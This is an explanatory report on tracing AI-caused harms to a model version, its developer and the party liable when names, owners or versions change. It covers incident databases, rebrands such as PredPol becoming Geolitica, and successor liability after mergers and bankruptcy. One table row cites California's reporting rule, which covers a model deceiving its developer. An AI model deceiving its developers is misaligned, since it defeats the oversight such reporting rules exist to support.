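# Keeping AI developers and models accountable when their names, owners or versions change

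## How a harm is traced to a model and a company

Tracing an AI harm means working back from an injury or loss to the AI model that contributed to it, the organisation that made the model, and the person or company now accountable for the harm. Investigators use records that several parties keep for their own reasons, such as chat logs, contracts, invoices, company registers and incident database entries. Most of these records identify models and companies by name, but companies rebrand and change hands, and developers retire models and put new ones behind the same menu entry. An investigator who starts a year after the event may find that the name in the complaint now refers to something else or is no longer in use.

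The AI Incident Database, a public collection that depends largely on volunteers, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) treat these figures as a sign of a trend, not as a full count. Each entry is an *incident record*, a description of a harm or near-harm involving an AI system, with the system and the parties involved. Almost every record includes a *developer*, the organisation or person that made the AI model or system, and a *deployer*, the organisation or person that puts it to use.

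### From the harm to whoever must answer

Suppose that on 3 March a customer of a pharmacy chain asks the assistant on its website whether a new painkiller is safe to take with her blood thinner. The assistant says yes. She takes both and goes to hospital with internal bleeding. The pharmacy bought the assistant, called DoseDesk, from a small software firm named Fennick. Fennick has not trained a model of its own, so DoseDesk passes each question to Wren, a language model that a business trading as Wren AI rents out over the internet. The names are fictitious.

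| Link | Answer in this case | Evidence that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to product | DoseDesk, on the pharmacy's website | The customer's screenshot, the hospital's notes, the pharmacy's time-stamped chat log |
| Product to model version | Wren, in the version of 11 February | Fennick's log of requests to Wren; Wren AI's record of which version was running on 3 March |
| Model version to developer | Marlow Compute Ltd, which trades as Wren AI | Wren AI's terms of service and invoices; the company register |
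| Developer to owner | Halden Group, which one investor controls | Marlow's share register, Halden's accounts, a filing on ownership |
| Developer and owner to whoever must answer | Marlow, Fennick, the pharmacy, Halden or a later buyer, depending on the claim | Supply contracts, sale agreements, statutes, court orders |

No single party holds all of this. The customer's screenshot shows the pharmacy's logo and perhaps the word DoseDesk, but neither Wren nor Marlow.

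The step from product to model version is probably the easiest to lose. Fennick's software requested "wren-latest", an *alias*, which is a model name that the provider can point to different versions over time. By April the alias no longer points to the February version, and unless Fennick's log kept the exact version that answered, only Marlow can say which one the customer was talking to. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, recommend logging the version identifier together with inputs and outputs, and keeping a time-stamped history of model updates, further training and changes to safety filters. Published practice falls well short of this. They read the public safety frameworks of eleven leading developers and found an explicit commitment on "downstream attribution" in only two, Microsoft's and NVIDIA's, though the other nine developers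 may do more internally than they publish. EU law gives the evidence some protection after a serious incident, because the provider of a high-risk system must tell the authorities before altering it in ways that could affect a later inquiry into the causes (*Article 73*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

Answering for a harm can mean paying compensation, filing a report or obeying an order, and these duties can fall on different parties. Under the EU's AI Act, most duties fall on the "provider". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service "under its own name or trademark". Fennick is therefore the provider of DoseDesk, even though it never trained a model, and Marlow is the provider of Wren.

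Under this scheme, changing a system's label can transfer the duties attached to it. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a third party that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market becomes that system's provider in place of the original one. If DoseDesk counted as high-risk and the pharmacy renamed it "Ask Your Pharmacist", the pharmacy would take over Fennick's regulatory duties. Fennick would normally still owe the pharmacy documentation, technical access and a list of known failure modes. These rules don't determine who pays the customer. They also don't bind anyone yet, because the EU has postponed the chapter's obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

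### Names, identifiers and the things behind them

The owner of a name can drop it, reuse it or lend it to someone else. A *persistent identifier* is a code that singles out one company, model or object and stays with it when its name or owner changes. If Marlow renames itself Plover Systems, its number on the company register stays the same. For a model file, the nearest equivalent is a *hash*, a short code that a program computes from the file and that changes if any bit of the file changes. The hash of the February version of Wren will match the hash of any exact copy, whatever the copy is called, but it won't show who owns the copy.

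A company's brand is likewise distinct from the company itself. Wren AI is a brand, while Marlow is a *legal entity*, a body that can own property, sue and be sued, whatever brand it trades under. A court claim or a fine generally has to name the entity. One entity can run several brands, and a brand can move quickly from one entity to another. The *beneficial owner* is the person who ultimately owns or controls the entity, even if through a chain of other companies. Some of those may be *shell companies*, which have little or no business of their own. *Entity resolution* is the work of establishing that different names, such as "Wren AI", "Marlow Compute" and "Marlow Compute Ltd", refer to the same company.

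Training sets the numbers inside a model, called its weights, which largely determine what it produces. A *model version* is one fixed set of weights, whereas "Wren" is a family name covering all versions. The product, DoseDesk, adds instructions, filters, search tools and a screen. If Fennick's instructions told the model to keep replies short and leave out warnings, the fault may lie in DoseDesk, and the same version of Wren may answer safely elsewhere. If Fennick also trained Wren further on pharmacy leaflets, the result would be a *derived model*, with new weights, a new hash and a second developer. Real supply chains regularly branch in these ways, and CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) describes them as often far more complex and dynamic than the fixed roles in the AI Act.

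Reporting forms capture these distinctions unevenly. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, compared two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. Both had fields for developer and deployer, but neither had one for the application's version. The European Commission's form, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, asks for the product's number in an EU database, its serial or batch number and its software version. The template that Sidhu and colleagues propose requires the model's name and version, but the fields it lists for the system do not include the company that made it. New York's law requires four items, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and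 whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could complete all four without giving a version. Each system would therefore record a different part of the chain in the pharmacy case, and linking the records would depend on names.

### What an unbroken history is for

The most obvious use of recording the model version is to spot repeat failures. A second patient, in another country, might get the same bad advice from a product with a different name that also runs on the February version of Wren. The two incident records would list different products, deployers and countries, so only the model version would connect them.

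Reporting rules mostly treat each incident separately. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested ten incidents against criteria for deciding when a case needs an international response. Two of them, a wave of non-consensual deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbot use, crossed the threshold only because the criteria allowed related events with a common root cause to count together. The set is small and the criteria are the researchers' own, but the contrast they draw with existing law is fair. EU rules require banks and other financial firms to group related IT incidents that share a root cause, while neither the AI Act nor California's law has a working equivalent. Schwab and colleagues searched twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and found no rule requiring anyone to aggregate reports across providers or compare them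 across models. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and either answer depends on someone being able to tell that it is the same failure.

A history also helps companies warn everyone who depends on a faulty model. If Marlow discovers the fault, it has to warn Fennick and every other firm whose product calls that version, and those firms have to warn their own customers. Anyone considering buying Marlow needs the same information, because past complaints affect what the company is worth and what it may owe.

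Many legal systems treat a firm more severely if it kept selling a product after learning of a defect. Suppose a hospital complained to Marlow in January about Wren and blood thinners, and Marlow later sold the same weights as "Heron". The complaint is of little use to a person whom Heron harms in May unless she can show that Heron and the earlier Wren are the same model. If a different company now sells Heron, she may also have to show that the new seller knew about the complaint.

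Regulators also need the history when they issue orders. Under the AI Act, a recall aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it, while a withdrawal aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. An order for either must identify the system and the party it binds. An order against Marlow concerning "Wren" achieves little if a company the order doesn't name is selling the same weights as "Heron".

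### Five changes that break the chain

1. **A new company name.** Marlow becomes Plover Systems. The legal entity and its debts are the same, but a search for "Marlow" misses every record filed afterwards.
2. **A new owner.** Halden sells its shares in Marlow. Marlow still owes whatever it owed, while the people who control its conduct and its money are different.
3. **A new legal entity.** Marlow sells the weights, the code and the Wren brand to another company, keeps the liabilities and winds itself up. Customers notice nothing. Whether the buyer answers for the March injury is a question of *successor liability*, the rules that decide when a buyer answers for harms caused by the business it bought.
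4. **A new model name.** The February weights go on sale as Heron, and their incident record stays behind under Wren.
5. **New contents under an old name.** "wren-latest" keeps its name and gets new weights. Anyone who repeats the customer's question in June is testing a different model, and a safe reply proves nothing about March.

A new name is a visible sign that something has changed, but the owner, entity or contents behind a name can change while the name stays the same, so an investigator may not know there is a gap to look for. One deal can also bring several changes. For example, a buyer of Marlow's assets might move Wren into a new entity, rename it and retrain it within a month.

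### Who collects incident reports today

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that voluntary projects still do most of the reporting. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC take submissions from the public, and the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, monitors news media. Regulators became involved more recently. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The definitions below follow Sidhu and colleagues, and New York's deadline comes from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

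| Collector | What counts | Near misses | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system | Yes | None |
| AIAAIC | A sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm | Yes | None |
| OECD | An event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | No | None |
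| EU authorities ("serious incident") | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights duties; serious harm to property or the environment | No | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure |
| California ("critical safety incident") | Theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights, or loss of control of the model, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises such a risk | Only the deception case | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
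| New York, from January 2027 | California's definition | As in California | 72 hours |

The pharmacy case would qualify for the voluntary databases and meet the OECD's definition. In the EU it would be a serious incident, but Article 73 would require a report only if DoseDesk counted as high-risk. In California it would almost certainly not qualify, since one hospital admission falls far short of a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. If a pharmacist had caught the error in time, only the two voluntary databases would have covered it.

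Ownership can determine which regulator receives a report. Since July 2026, the EU's AI Office has supervised AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and it receives serious-incident reports about them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). If Halden owned both Marlow and Fennick, the AI Office would supervise DoseDesk. If Halden then sold Fennick, supervision would presumably return to national authorities.

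California exempts its reports from public-records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that legislators and the governor will see them, possibly with trade secrets redacted, and that the state's first summary is due in 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot check whether a confidential state filing and a public database entry concern the same model.

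## What a change of company name does to incident records

When a company changes its name, its history in an incident database can be split between the old and new names, even though the legal entity is the same. This happens because the people who compile these databases work mostly from news articles and file each incident under the names used there. Someone then has to work out which names refer to the same company, and editors at the AI Incident Database do this by hand.

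### How a news report becomes an entry

Anyone can submit an article to the database through a public web form, and editors review it before adding it. Richards, Benn and Zilka found in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) that most submitters have sent a single report, a handful have sent hundreds, and the busiest are current or former editors.

The editors decide whether the article describes an incident and whether that incident is already in the database, and neither is always obvious. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when it began, and an editor could count it as one incident or as one per family.

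Next, the editors enter the parties involved. Under their guide, anyone who produced "either the parts or the whole" of the system is a developer, so one incident can have several. Meta, for instance, is listed as a developer in an incident about a Chinese surveillance campaign because the campaign's operators reportedly built their system on Meta's open Llama model. Editors can enter a placeholder such as "unknown-hacker" when nobody knows who was responsible.

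The website then gathers every incident that carries a given name onto one page. The database uses the term "entity" for anything named this way, whether a company, a product, a government or a group of victims. Each entity's page has separate lists for the incidents in which it was the developer, the deployer, both, the harmed party or the system involved.

None of these steps supplies a company number. A reporter may write "Facebook", "Meta" or "Instagram's owner", depending on the year and the story, and will seldom give the legal entity's registered name. *Exploration of Entity Identification and Graph-based Relationship Curation* (Muzaffar, Thirumal Reddy and Bazargun, 2025) describes staff sifting through thousands of articles to work out which names refer to the same company, and warns that the work will grow with the database. A computer can easily compare spellings, but deciding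 that two different names mean the same company takes outside knowledge that the article behind the entry often doesn't contain.

The AI Incident Database was partly inspired by the CVE Program, a catalogue that gives each known software vulnerability its own reference so that everyone can discuss the same flaw. The database numbers its incidents in a similar way, and Incident 255 will keep its number even if every company in it changes its name. But the number identifies only the event, so it doesn't connect a company's old name to its new one.

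### One company under several names

Facebook, Inc. became Meta Platforms, Inc. in 2021. The AI Incident Database's *Meta* page shows Meta, Facebook, Instagram and Meta AI as separate entities, each with its own lists of incidents. The database's *Meta AI* page also shows Meta Platforms as a separate entity. The same page has separate entries for "Inflection AI Pi" and "Inflection Pi", two names for the same chatbot.

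Editors sometimes deal with a name change by listing one incident under several names. In November 2022 Meta released a generator of scientific papers that sometimes produced bad science, and the record lists Meta, Facebook and Meta AI each as both developer and deployer. The records on hate speech in Myanmar and Ethiopia, dated 2018 and 2019, list both Facebook and Meta, although the company was not yet called Meta. Readers can therefore find these cases on either the Facebook or the Meta page. But editors must remember to add both names every time, and anyone who adds Meta's total to Facebook's will count the shared incidents twice.

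Separate entries can be useful, because Facebook is still the name of a social network and a researcher may want its incidents separately from Instagram's. But the pages don't state how entities are related, with labels such as "former name of" or "product of". Their "Related Entities" section lists every entity that appears in the same incidents, so Meta's includes Facebook, LinkedIn, the investor Bill Ackman and the Rohingya people.

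Researchers who use the data have to account for companies' multiple names themselves. To count how often large technology companies appear, Richards and colleagues listed 16 names by hand. The list includes "meta" and "facebook", "tiktok" and "bytedance", and "alphabet", "google" and "youtube", so the 16 names stand for at most 12 corporate groups. It has "twitter" but not X, Twitter's name since 2023, and it has neither Instagram nor WhatsApp, so it would miss an incident filed only under one of those names. The next research team will have to make its own list, which may omit different names.

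### Matching names by machine

Muzaffar and colleagues, business students at George Washington University, tried to automate part of this work. They ran the names already in the database through a small language model that turns each one into a *text embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar wording or meaning. They then used a standard method called k-means to sort the names into 100 clusters of similar embeddings, read through each cluster and labeled it.

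They used the labelled names to build a graph in which each point is a developer, deployer or alleged victim and each line is a relationship. Some lines connect a developer to the organisation that deployed its system, and others connect a developer or deployer to the people it allegedly harmed. A user can click through the graph to see, for example, which deployers cluster around one supplier.

The students acknowledge that labelling clusters by hand was slow and that the embeddings and clusters need better tuning for incident data. Their post doesn't report how often the method groups the right names together. The method is also poorly suited to tracking renames, because k-means assigns every name to one of a fixed number of groups, even if no other name refers to the same organisation. With 100 groups for a far larger set of names, a cluster can contain similar organisations, such as police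 departments, that are all distinct.

Similarity between names helps match variants like "Inflection AI Pi" and "Inflection Pi". It helps much less when a company rebrands, because the new name is usually unlike the old one. "PredPol" and "Geolitica", for example, have almost nothing in common. To connect them, a person or a program has to find the company's announcement of the change. An AI agent that can search the web could probably find it quickly, but an editor would still want to see the announcement and its date before joining the records.

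### From PredPol to SoundThinking

PredPol sold US police forces software that marked 500-by-500-foot boxes on a map where it predicted crime during a given shift. On 4 March 2021 the company became Geolitica. That December, The Markup, which investigates technology, published an analysis of the predictions with Gizmodo. Reporters had found 7.4 million predictions on an open storage server linked from the Los Angeles police website. After removing foreign agencies, short runs of data and predictions from outside contract periods, they had 5.9 million for 38 agencies. The neighbourhoods where the software predicted crime most often were poorer and had more Black and Latino residents than those where it rarely did.

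The reporters had downloaded the data in January 2021, so every prediction in it predates the new name. By the time the company answered questions about the findings, it was called Geolitica. It dismissed the reports as "found on the internet" but did not dispute that they were genuine, and it said the software simply followed reported crime. An editor working from this story has to decide whether to record the developer as PredPol, Geolitica or both.

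Two years later, in 2023, The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* reported that Geolitica would cease operations at the end of the year. SoundThinking, a larger police supplier, had hired its engineers but not its senior leaders, was acquiring some of its intellectual property, and was moving its customers to SoundThinking's own patrol software. Geolitica had posted nothing about this on its website or social media accounts. The Markup also tested 23,631 of the software's predictions for police in Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018, and found that fewer than 100 matched a crime reported later. The company was called PredPol when the software made those predictions, but the finding was published under the name Geolitica.

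SoundThinking had itself been ShotSpotter until April 2023, and its products have changed names as well.

| Product | Earlier names | Name after April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gunshot detection | ShotSpotter Flex, ShotSpotter Respond | ShotSpotter |
| Patrol planning | HunchLab, ShotSpotter Missions, ShotSpotter Connect | ResourceRouter |
| Search engine for police records | COPLINK X | CrimeTracer |
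| Case management | ShotSpotter Investigate | CaseBuilder |

The patrol software HunchLab has had four names. Azavea sold HunchLab, a competitor of PredPol, to ShotSpotter in 2018. A ShotSpotter release then described ShotSpotter Missions as "formerly HunchLab", and ShotSpotter (2020) announced the change from Missions to Connect. The Atlas of Surveillance's *St. Louis County Police Department* entry still gives the product as "Hunchlab (now Shotspotter Connect)" and the vendor as ShotSpotter. Two further name changes have since made that entry out of date. If the entry had included a date beside "now", readers could have judged how far to trust it.

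In a record from 2022, "ShotSpotter" can mean the company or its gunshot detector, but today it means only the detector. Richards and colleagues counted seven incidents in the AI Incident Database that involve police use of ShotSpotter. Because the product kept its name, a search for "ShotSpotter" will still find such cases, but a search for "SoundThinking" will find them only if an editor has linked the company to the product.

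It is harder to decide how to link SoundThinking to PredPol. EFF, a digital rights group, wrote that SoundThinking was reportedly buying Geolitica and treated the deal as a merger. SoundThinking told The Markup that it would use some of Geolitica's algorithms but had bought none of its crime-prediction technology or source code. If that is right, filing the PredPol findings under SoundThinking would attach them to a product that may share none of the tested code. But recording no link would hide that the engineers, the customers and part of the intellectual property went to one buyer. A fair record would list which of these moved and when, and would attribute the claim about source code to SoundThinking. Whether SoundThinking also took on any legal responsibility is a separate question that depends on the rules for asset purchases.

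### Why companies say they rename

Geolitica (2021) explained that people had come to use "predictive policing" for things the company did not do, such as facial recognition and forecasts about individuals. Some police forces had switched off the software's predictions and were using it to plan and record patrols, so the company wanted a name that fitted "patrol operations management". Critics saw the change as cosmetic. Techdirt's *Unsecured Data Leak Shows Predicitive Policing Is Just Tech-Washed* called the new name banal and pointed out that the renaming did not change the underlying algorithms.

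There is evidence for both readings. A 2022 sales presentation obtained by The Markup offered three levels of service, and only the most expensive included automated patrol guidance. The police in San Ramon, California, bought the cheapest. This supports the company's account of where its business was going, but the company was still selling the part that had drawn the criticism. Its founders had found in 2018 that the algorithm would have targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods in Indianapolis far more heavily than white ones, and its chief executive confirmed to The Markup that the company had not adjusted the software in response.

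ShotSpotter's change of name to SoundThinking is a similar case. SoundThinking (2023) said that the new name reflected a wider focus on public safety. In a Q&A for the launch, the company explained the timing by saying it had just completed its suite of four products. S.T.O.P. (2023), a New York privacy group, pointed instead to the one-third fall in the company's share price the week before. Chicago had just elected a mayor who promised to end its ShotSpotter contract, worth about $8 million a year according to The Marshall Project's *How Tech Like ShotSpotter Thrives Despite Public Pushback* (2023). Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Attempts To Memory Hole Itself, Rebrands As ‘SoundThinking’* also suspected the company of trying to escape bad news, but noted that its flagship product still carried the old name.

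The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a listed company can hardly design a new name, a website and a product range within a week of an election. The work had very likely begun earlier. But ShotSpotter had attracted criticism for years, and a wish to leave that criticism behind could have shaped the plan from the start. Companies occasionally admit to such a motive. According to The Marshall Project, when Taser International became Axon in 2017, its chief executive called the new brand "less polarizing".

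Northpointe makes COMPAS, software that courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It took the name equivant in 2017, the year after ProPublica reported that the scores were biased against Black defendants. Two sister companies adopted the name at the same time, so the change also has an ordinary commercial explanation.

A company's motive for changing its name matters little for record keeping. An honest change splits its history as much as an evasive one, and an editor can record the old name, the new name and the date without deciding which kind it was.

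### What a split or a false match costs

Suppose a hospital group looks up every AI supplier in an incident database before signing a contract. Five or more incidents in the past three years trigger a safety review. One bidder is Plover Systems, formerly Marlow Compute, the fictitious company whose model gave the dangerous advice in the pharmacy case. Reporters have called it Wren AI, Marlow Compute and Plover Systems at different times.

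| Name searched | Incidents listed | Safety review? |
|---|---|---|
| Wren AI | 4 | No |
| Marlow Compute | 4 | No |
| Plover Systems | 3 | No |
| All three names, each incident counted once | 9 | Yes |

The three lists add up to 11, but two incidents appear under both Wren AI and Marlow Compute, so there are nine separate incidents. The hospital group signs after seeing only three of them, even though nine is nearly twice the threshold.

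Suppose that the database's editors respond by merging the records of companies with similar names. Marlow Analytics, an unrelated firm that forecasts crop yields, has two incidents of its own, but merging its record with Marlow Compute's gives it six. Marlow Analytics now faces a review, and perhaps loses a contract, because of medical advice that it had nothing to do with. Plover Systems still shows three incidents, because its name doesn't resemble Marlow Compute's.

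False matches multiply quickly when software compares every name with every other. A database with 1,000 company names contains 499,500 possible pairs. If 40 of these pairs are two names for the same company, a program that finds all 40 but wrongly matches one in every 10,000 of the remaining pairs will produce about 50 false matches. More than half of its suggestions will then be wrong. One false match between two companies with several names each will also merge all of those names into a single record.

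These numbers are a reason to use software to find possible matches and have a person confirm each one against a document, such as a press release or a company register. It also helps to keep the original name on every incident and store the match as a separate link, so that an editor who discovers a false match can separate the two histories by deleting the link, without changing the incident records.

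### Whether a known name leads to a response

All this work rests on the assumption that knowing who is responsible makes some difference. Richards and colleagues tested a version of that assumption on 962 incidents and 4,743 associated reports downloaded from the AI Incident Database in March 2025. Developer and deployer were both known in 71.5% of the incidents. They then looked at the 48 incidents for which editors had tagged at least one report as a response.

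The study found that incidents with a single, known responsible party drew fewer responses relative to their number, the opposite of what we would expect if identification led to accountability. Incidents in which one organisation was both developer and deployer made up about 45% of the database but only 33% of those with a response. Incidents in which neither the developer nor the deployer was known made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with a response.

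The second comparison needs care because editors meant the tag for official statements from the developer or deployer, but only five of the 163 tagged reports fit that definition. Most unknown-party incidents involved deepfakes, and the responses to them came from parents, schools, police and lawmakers. For example, after students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of classmates, politicians proposed new laws. Such responses are public reactions to having nobody to hold responsible, and they don't show that anonymous developers behave more accountably than named ones. The sample is also small, and it reflects what English-language media covered and what a few submitters chose to send in.

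The weaker conclusion, that naming a company is often not enough to make it answer for harm, is still well supported. Among incidents that drew a response, the study found seven in which a company had deployed its own system and harmed users. In three, public authorities held the company to account, in some cases under existing trade or data law. In most of the others, the company did little more than acknowledge the problem or switch off a feature. Microsoft wrote a blog post when its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages, but it opened a formal inquiry within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation. The response seems to have depended on whether the injured side, or a regulator acting for it, had power over the company.

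This limits the case for tracking names but does not defeat it. A linked history alone will not produce an apology or compensation, so tracking for that purpose also requires a regulator, a court or a customer who can act on the history. Richards and colleagues asked whether a party was identifiable in each incident, but did not test what happens when someone can see a company's incidents together under all its names. The hospital group can use such a history without cooperation from Plover Systems. The developer was also unidentifiable in 32% of incidents that harmed people, such as job applicants, through a system they had not signed up to use.

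## Who is liable after a merger, asset sale or bankruptcy

A buyer's liability for harms that a business caused before the sale depends largely on the legal form of the deal, which customers seldom see. Geolitica's police customers would have had the same new supplier whether SoundThinking had merged with the company, bought its shares or bought a few of its assets, but a person with a claim against Geolitica would have been in a different legal position in each case.

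The table shows who is usually liable under US law for the March injury in the pharmacy case. It applies if Marlow, the developer of Wren, was at fault and the deal came after the injury.

| Deal | What changes | Who answers for the March injury |
|---|---|---|
| Change of name | The name on the company register | Marlow, under its new name |
| Share purchase | Marlow's owner | Marlow |
| Statutory merger | Marlow becomes part of another company | The surviving company |
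| Asset purchase | The owner of the weights, code, brand and contracts | Marlow, unless an exception applies |
| Free-and-clear bankruptcy sale | The same assets move, under a court order | Marlow's bankruptcy estate |
| Licence and hire | Another company may use the technology and employs key staff | Marlow, plus the other company for anything it did itself |

After a share purchase, old claims affect the new owner only indirectly, by reducing the value of the company it bought. A court will make a shareholder pay directly only in unusual cases, such as when the shareholder has used the company as a front.

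In a statutory merger, two companies combine under a procedure set by company law. Under Section 259 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, the surviving company takes on the debts of both. A buyer can avoid taking on the old debts itself by merging the acquired company into a subsidiary created for the deal, where those debts stay. An incident record that lists only the parent company would then point a claimant to the wrong defendant.

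### Buying the assets and leaving the debts

The buyer in an asset purchase chooses what to take, and it doesn't normally answer for the seller's past. Most US states recognise four exceptions:

- The buyer agreed to take on the liability, expressly or by implication.
- The parties arranged the sale to escape the seller's debts.
- The sale was a merger in all but name (a "de facto merger").
- The buyer is a mere continuation of the seller, usually with the same owners and directors.

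Courts mostly agree on what assumption and fraud mean, although fraud is hard to prove. They disagree more about the other two exceptions, particularly about whether the seller's owners must have a stake in the buyer.

*Knapp v. North American Rockwell* (1974) concerned a worker at a pie company who caught his hand in a packing machine. The machine's maker had exchanged nearly all its assets for Rockwell shares the year before the accident. It still existed when the worker was hurt, but only as an empty company that was required to dissolve. A federal appeals court held that the worker could pursue Rockwell on the theory that the exchange was a de facto merger. The payment in shares helped his case because it made the seller's owners part-owners of the buyer, which a cash sale usually doesn't do.

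In *Turner v. Bituminous Casualty* (1976), a case involving a power press and a cash sale, Michigan's Supreme Court thought the form of payment should matter less to an injured person. It asked whether the business had continued with much the same products, name and people. Lawyers call this wider test "continuity of enterprise". *Product Line Liability Just Doesn't Fly*, an article for defence lawyers, lists Alabama, Michigan, Mississippi, New Hampshire and New York as states with some version of it.

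California went further in *Ray v. Alad* (1977). A man fell from a defective ladder whose maker had sold its plant, designs, name and customer list for cash and dissolved. The buyer kept making the same ladders under the same name. The state's Supreme Court held the buyer liable under what is now called the "product-line" rule. It reasoned that the sale had virtually destroyed the man's remedy against the original maker, that the buyer could spread the cost across its customers, and that a company benefiting from the old firm's goodwill should also bear the burdens attached to it. New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Washington have adopted versions of the rule, but most states have not. Critics object that it holds a buyer liable for a defect it did not create, and that sellers may break up a working business if nobody will buy it whole.

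If an unrelated company buys Wren for cash, the pharmacy's customer will probably lose under any test that depends on common owners. She has a better case under California's rule, provided Marlow has gone out of business and the buyer keeps selling Wren. But that rule was developed for manufactured goods. If the buyer keeps the name Wren but replaces the model, a court will have to decide whether the "product line" is the brand or the weights. The buyer may also have its own duty to warn customers. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, a successor that continues to service the old firm's customers can be liable for failing to warn them of a danger it knows or should know about.

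### Free-and-clear sales and the General Motors case

Bankruptcy gives a buyer stronger protection from the seller's liabilities. Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company sell its business with the court's permission. In a *free-and-clear sale*, the court's order is meant to transfer the assets without the seller's debts or the claims against it. The proceeds go to the bankruptcy estate. Lenders with security over the assets are paid first, and injured people generally share what remains with other unsecured creditors.

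General Motors' bankruptcy tested the limits of this protection, as the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit recounted in *In re Motors Liquidation Co* (2016). The carmaker ("Old GM") filed for bankruptcy on 1 June 2009. The bankruptcy court heard over 850 objections to the sale in three days, and forty days after the filing the business belonged to "New GM", in which the US Treasury held more than 60%. New GM took on fifteen categories of liability, including accidents after the sale and repairs under warranty. The sale order barred claims against it for Old GM's other liabilities.

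Old GM had not disclosed a dangerous ignition switch. A light knock could turn it off while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and airbags. Old GM approved the switch for production in 2002 although it had never passed the company's tests. Four years later engineers decided to redesign it but kept the same part number, so nothing showed that the part had changed. By May 2009 staff believed the switch was one of the two most likely reasons why airbags had failed in crashes. New GM began its recall only in February 2014. When owners and crash victims sued, New GM asked the bankruptcy court to enforce the sale order against them. The economic losses alone were estimated at $7 billion to $10 billion.

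| Claim against New GM | Did the sale order cover it? | Result on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes before the sale that involved the switch | Yes | New GM could not enforce the order |
| Owners' financial losses from the switch | Yes | New GM could not enforce the order |
| Owners' financial losses from other defects | Yes | Sent back to the bankruptcy court |
| New GM's own conduct after the sale | No | Claim could proceed |
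| Losses of people who bought used Old GM cars after the sale | No | Claim could proceed |

A sale order can bar a claim only if the claim stems from the seller's ownership of the assets and its conduct before the bankruptcy filing, and if the seller had some contact or relationship with the claimant. People who owned Old GM cars in 2009 had such a relationship, even though they didn't know about the defect. People who bought the cars second-hand later did not, because nobody could have identified them in 2009.

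Even claims that the order covered could survive if the claimants had not received fair notice of the sale. A bankrupt company must notify people directly if it knows of their claims or could learn of them with reasonable diligence. A published notice is enough for unknown claimants. Old GM knew about the switch, and federal law already required it to keep the name and address of each car's first buyer, but it gave these owners only a published notice.

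The bankruptcy court had thought that proper notice would have changed nothing, since it had rejected similar legal objections from others. The appeals court disagreed because the parties had negotiated the terms. State attorneys general, for example, had persuaded New GM to honour "lemon laws", which protect buyers of faulty cars, without arguing that any law required it to. With proper notice, switch victims might have won a concession too.

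The Supreme Court declined to hear New GM's appeal, according to Certpool. But removing the shield did not by itself make New GM liable. The appeals court never decided whether New GM was a liable successor, as the American Bankruptcy Institute pointed out. That depended on state law, which the trial judge had to work through state by state in *In re: General Motors LLC Ignition Switch Litigation* (Furman, 2017). In a later opinion, Furman (2018) dismissed the successor claims from Texas and Virginia, to which New York law applied, because the plaintiffs could not prove continuity of ownership between the two companies, as Seal (2018) reported in *GM Gets NY Law Liability Claims Tossed From Ignition MDL*. This result is hard to reconcile with New York's place on the defence lawyers' list.

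In December 2020 Furman approved a $120 million settlement of about 100 class actions over economic losses, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM Greenlighted for $120 Million Defective Ignition Switch Deal* (2020). Insurance Journal (2020) reported that New GM would pay up to $70 million and that a trust for Old GM's creditors would also contribute. The total was under 2% of the lower estimate of the losses, although the owners had struggled to prove the defect had cost them money. By then GM had paid more than $2.6 billion in penalties and settlements over the switches, including $900 million to settle a criminal case.

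### Licensing the technology and hiring the staff

In a licence-and-hire deal, a larger company pays to use an AI developer's technology and recruits its key people without buying the business, so the developer keeps its name, customers and debts. Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection AI, the maker of Pi, in March 2024. That August, Google took a non-exclusive licence to the language-model technology of Character.AI, an app on which people chat with invented characters. It also hired the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and some of their researchers. The Wall Street Journal put the price at about $2.7 billion.

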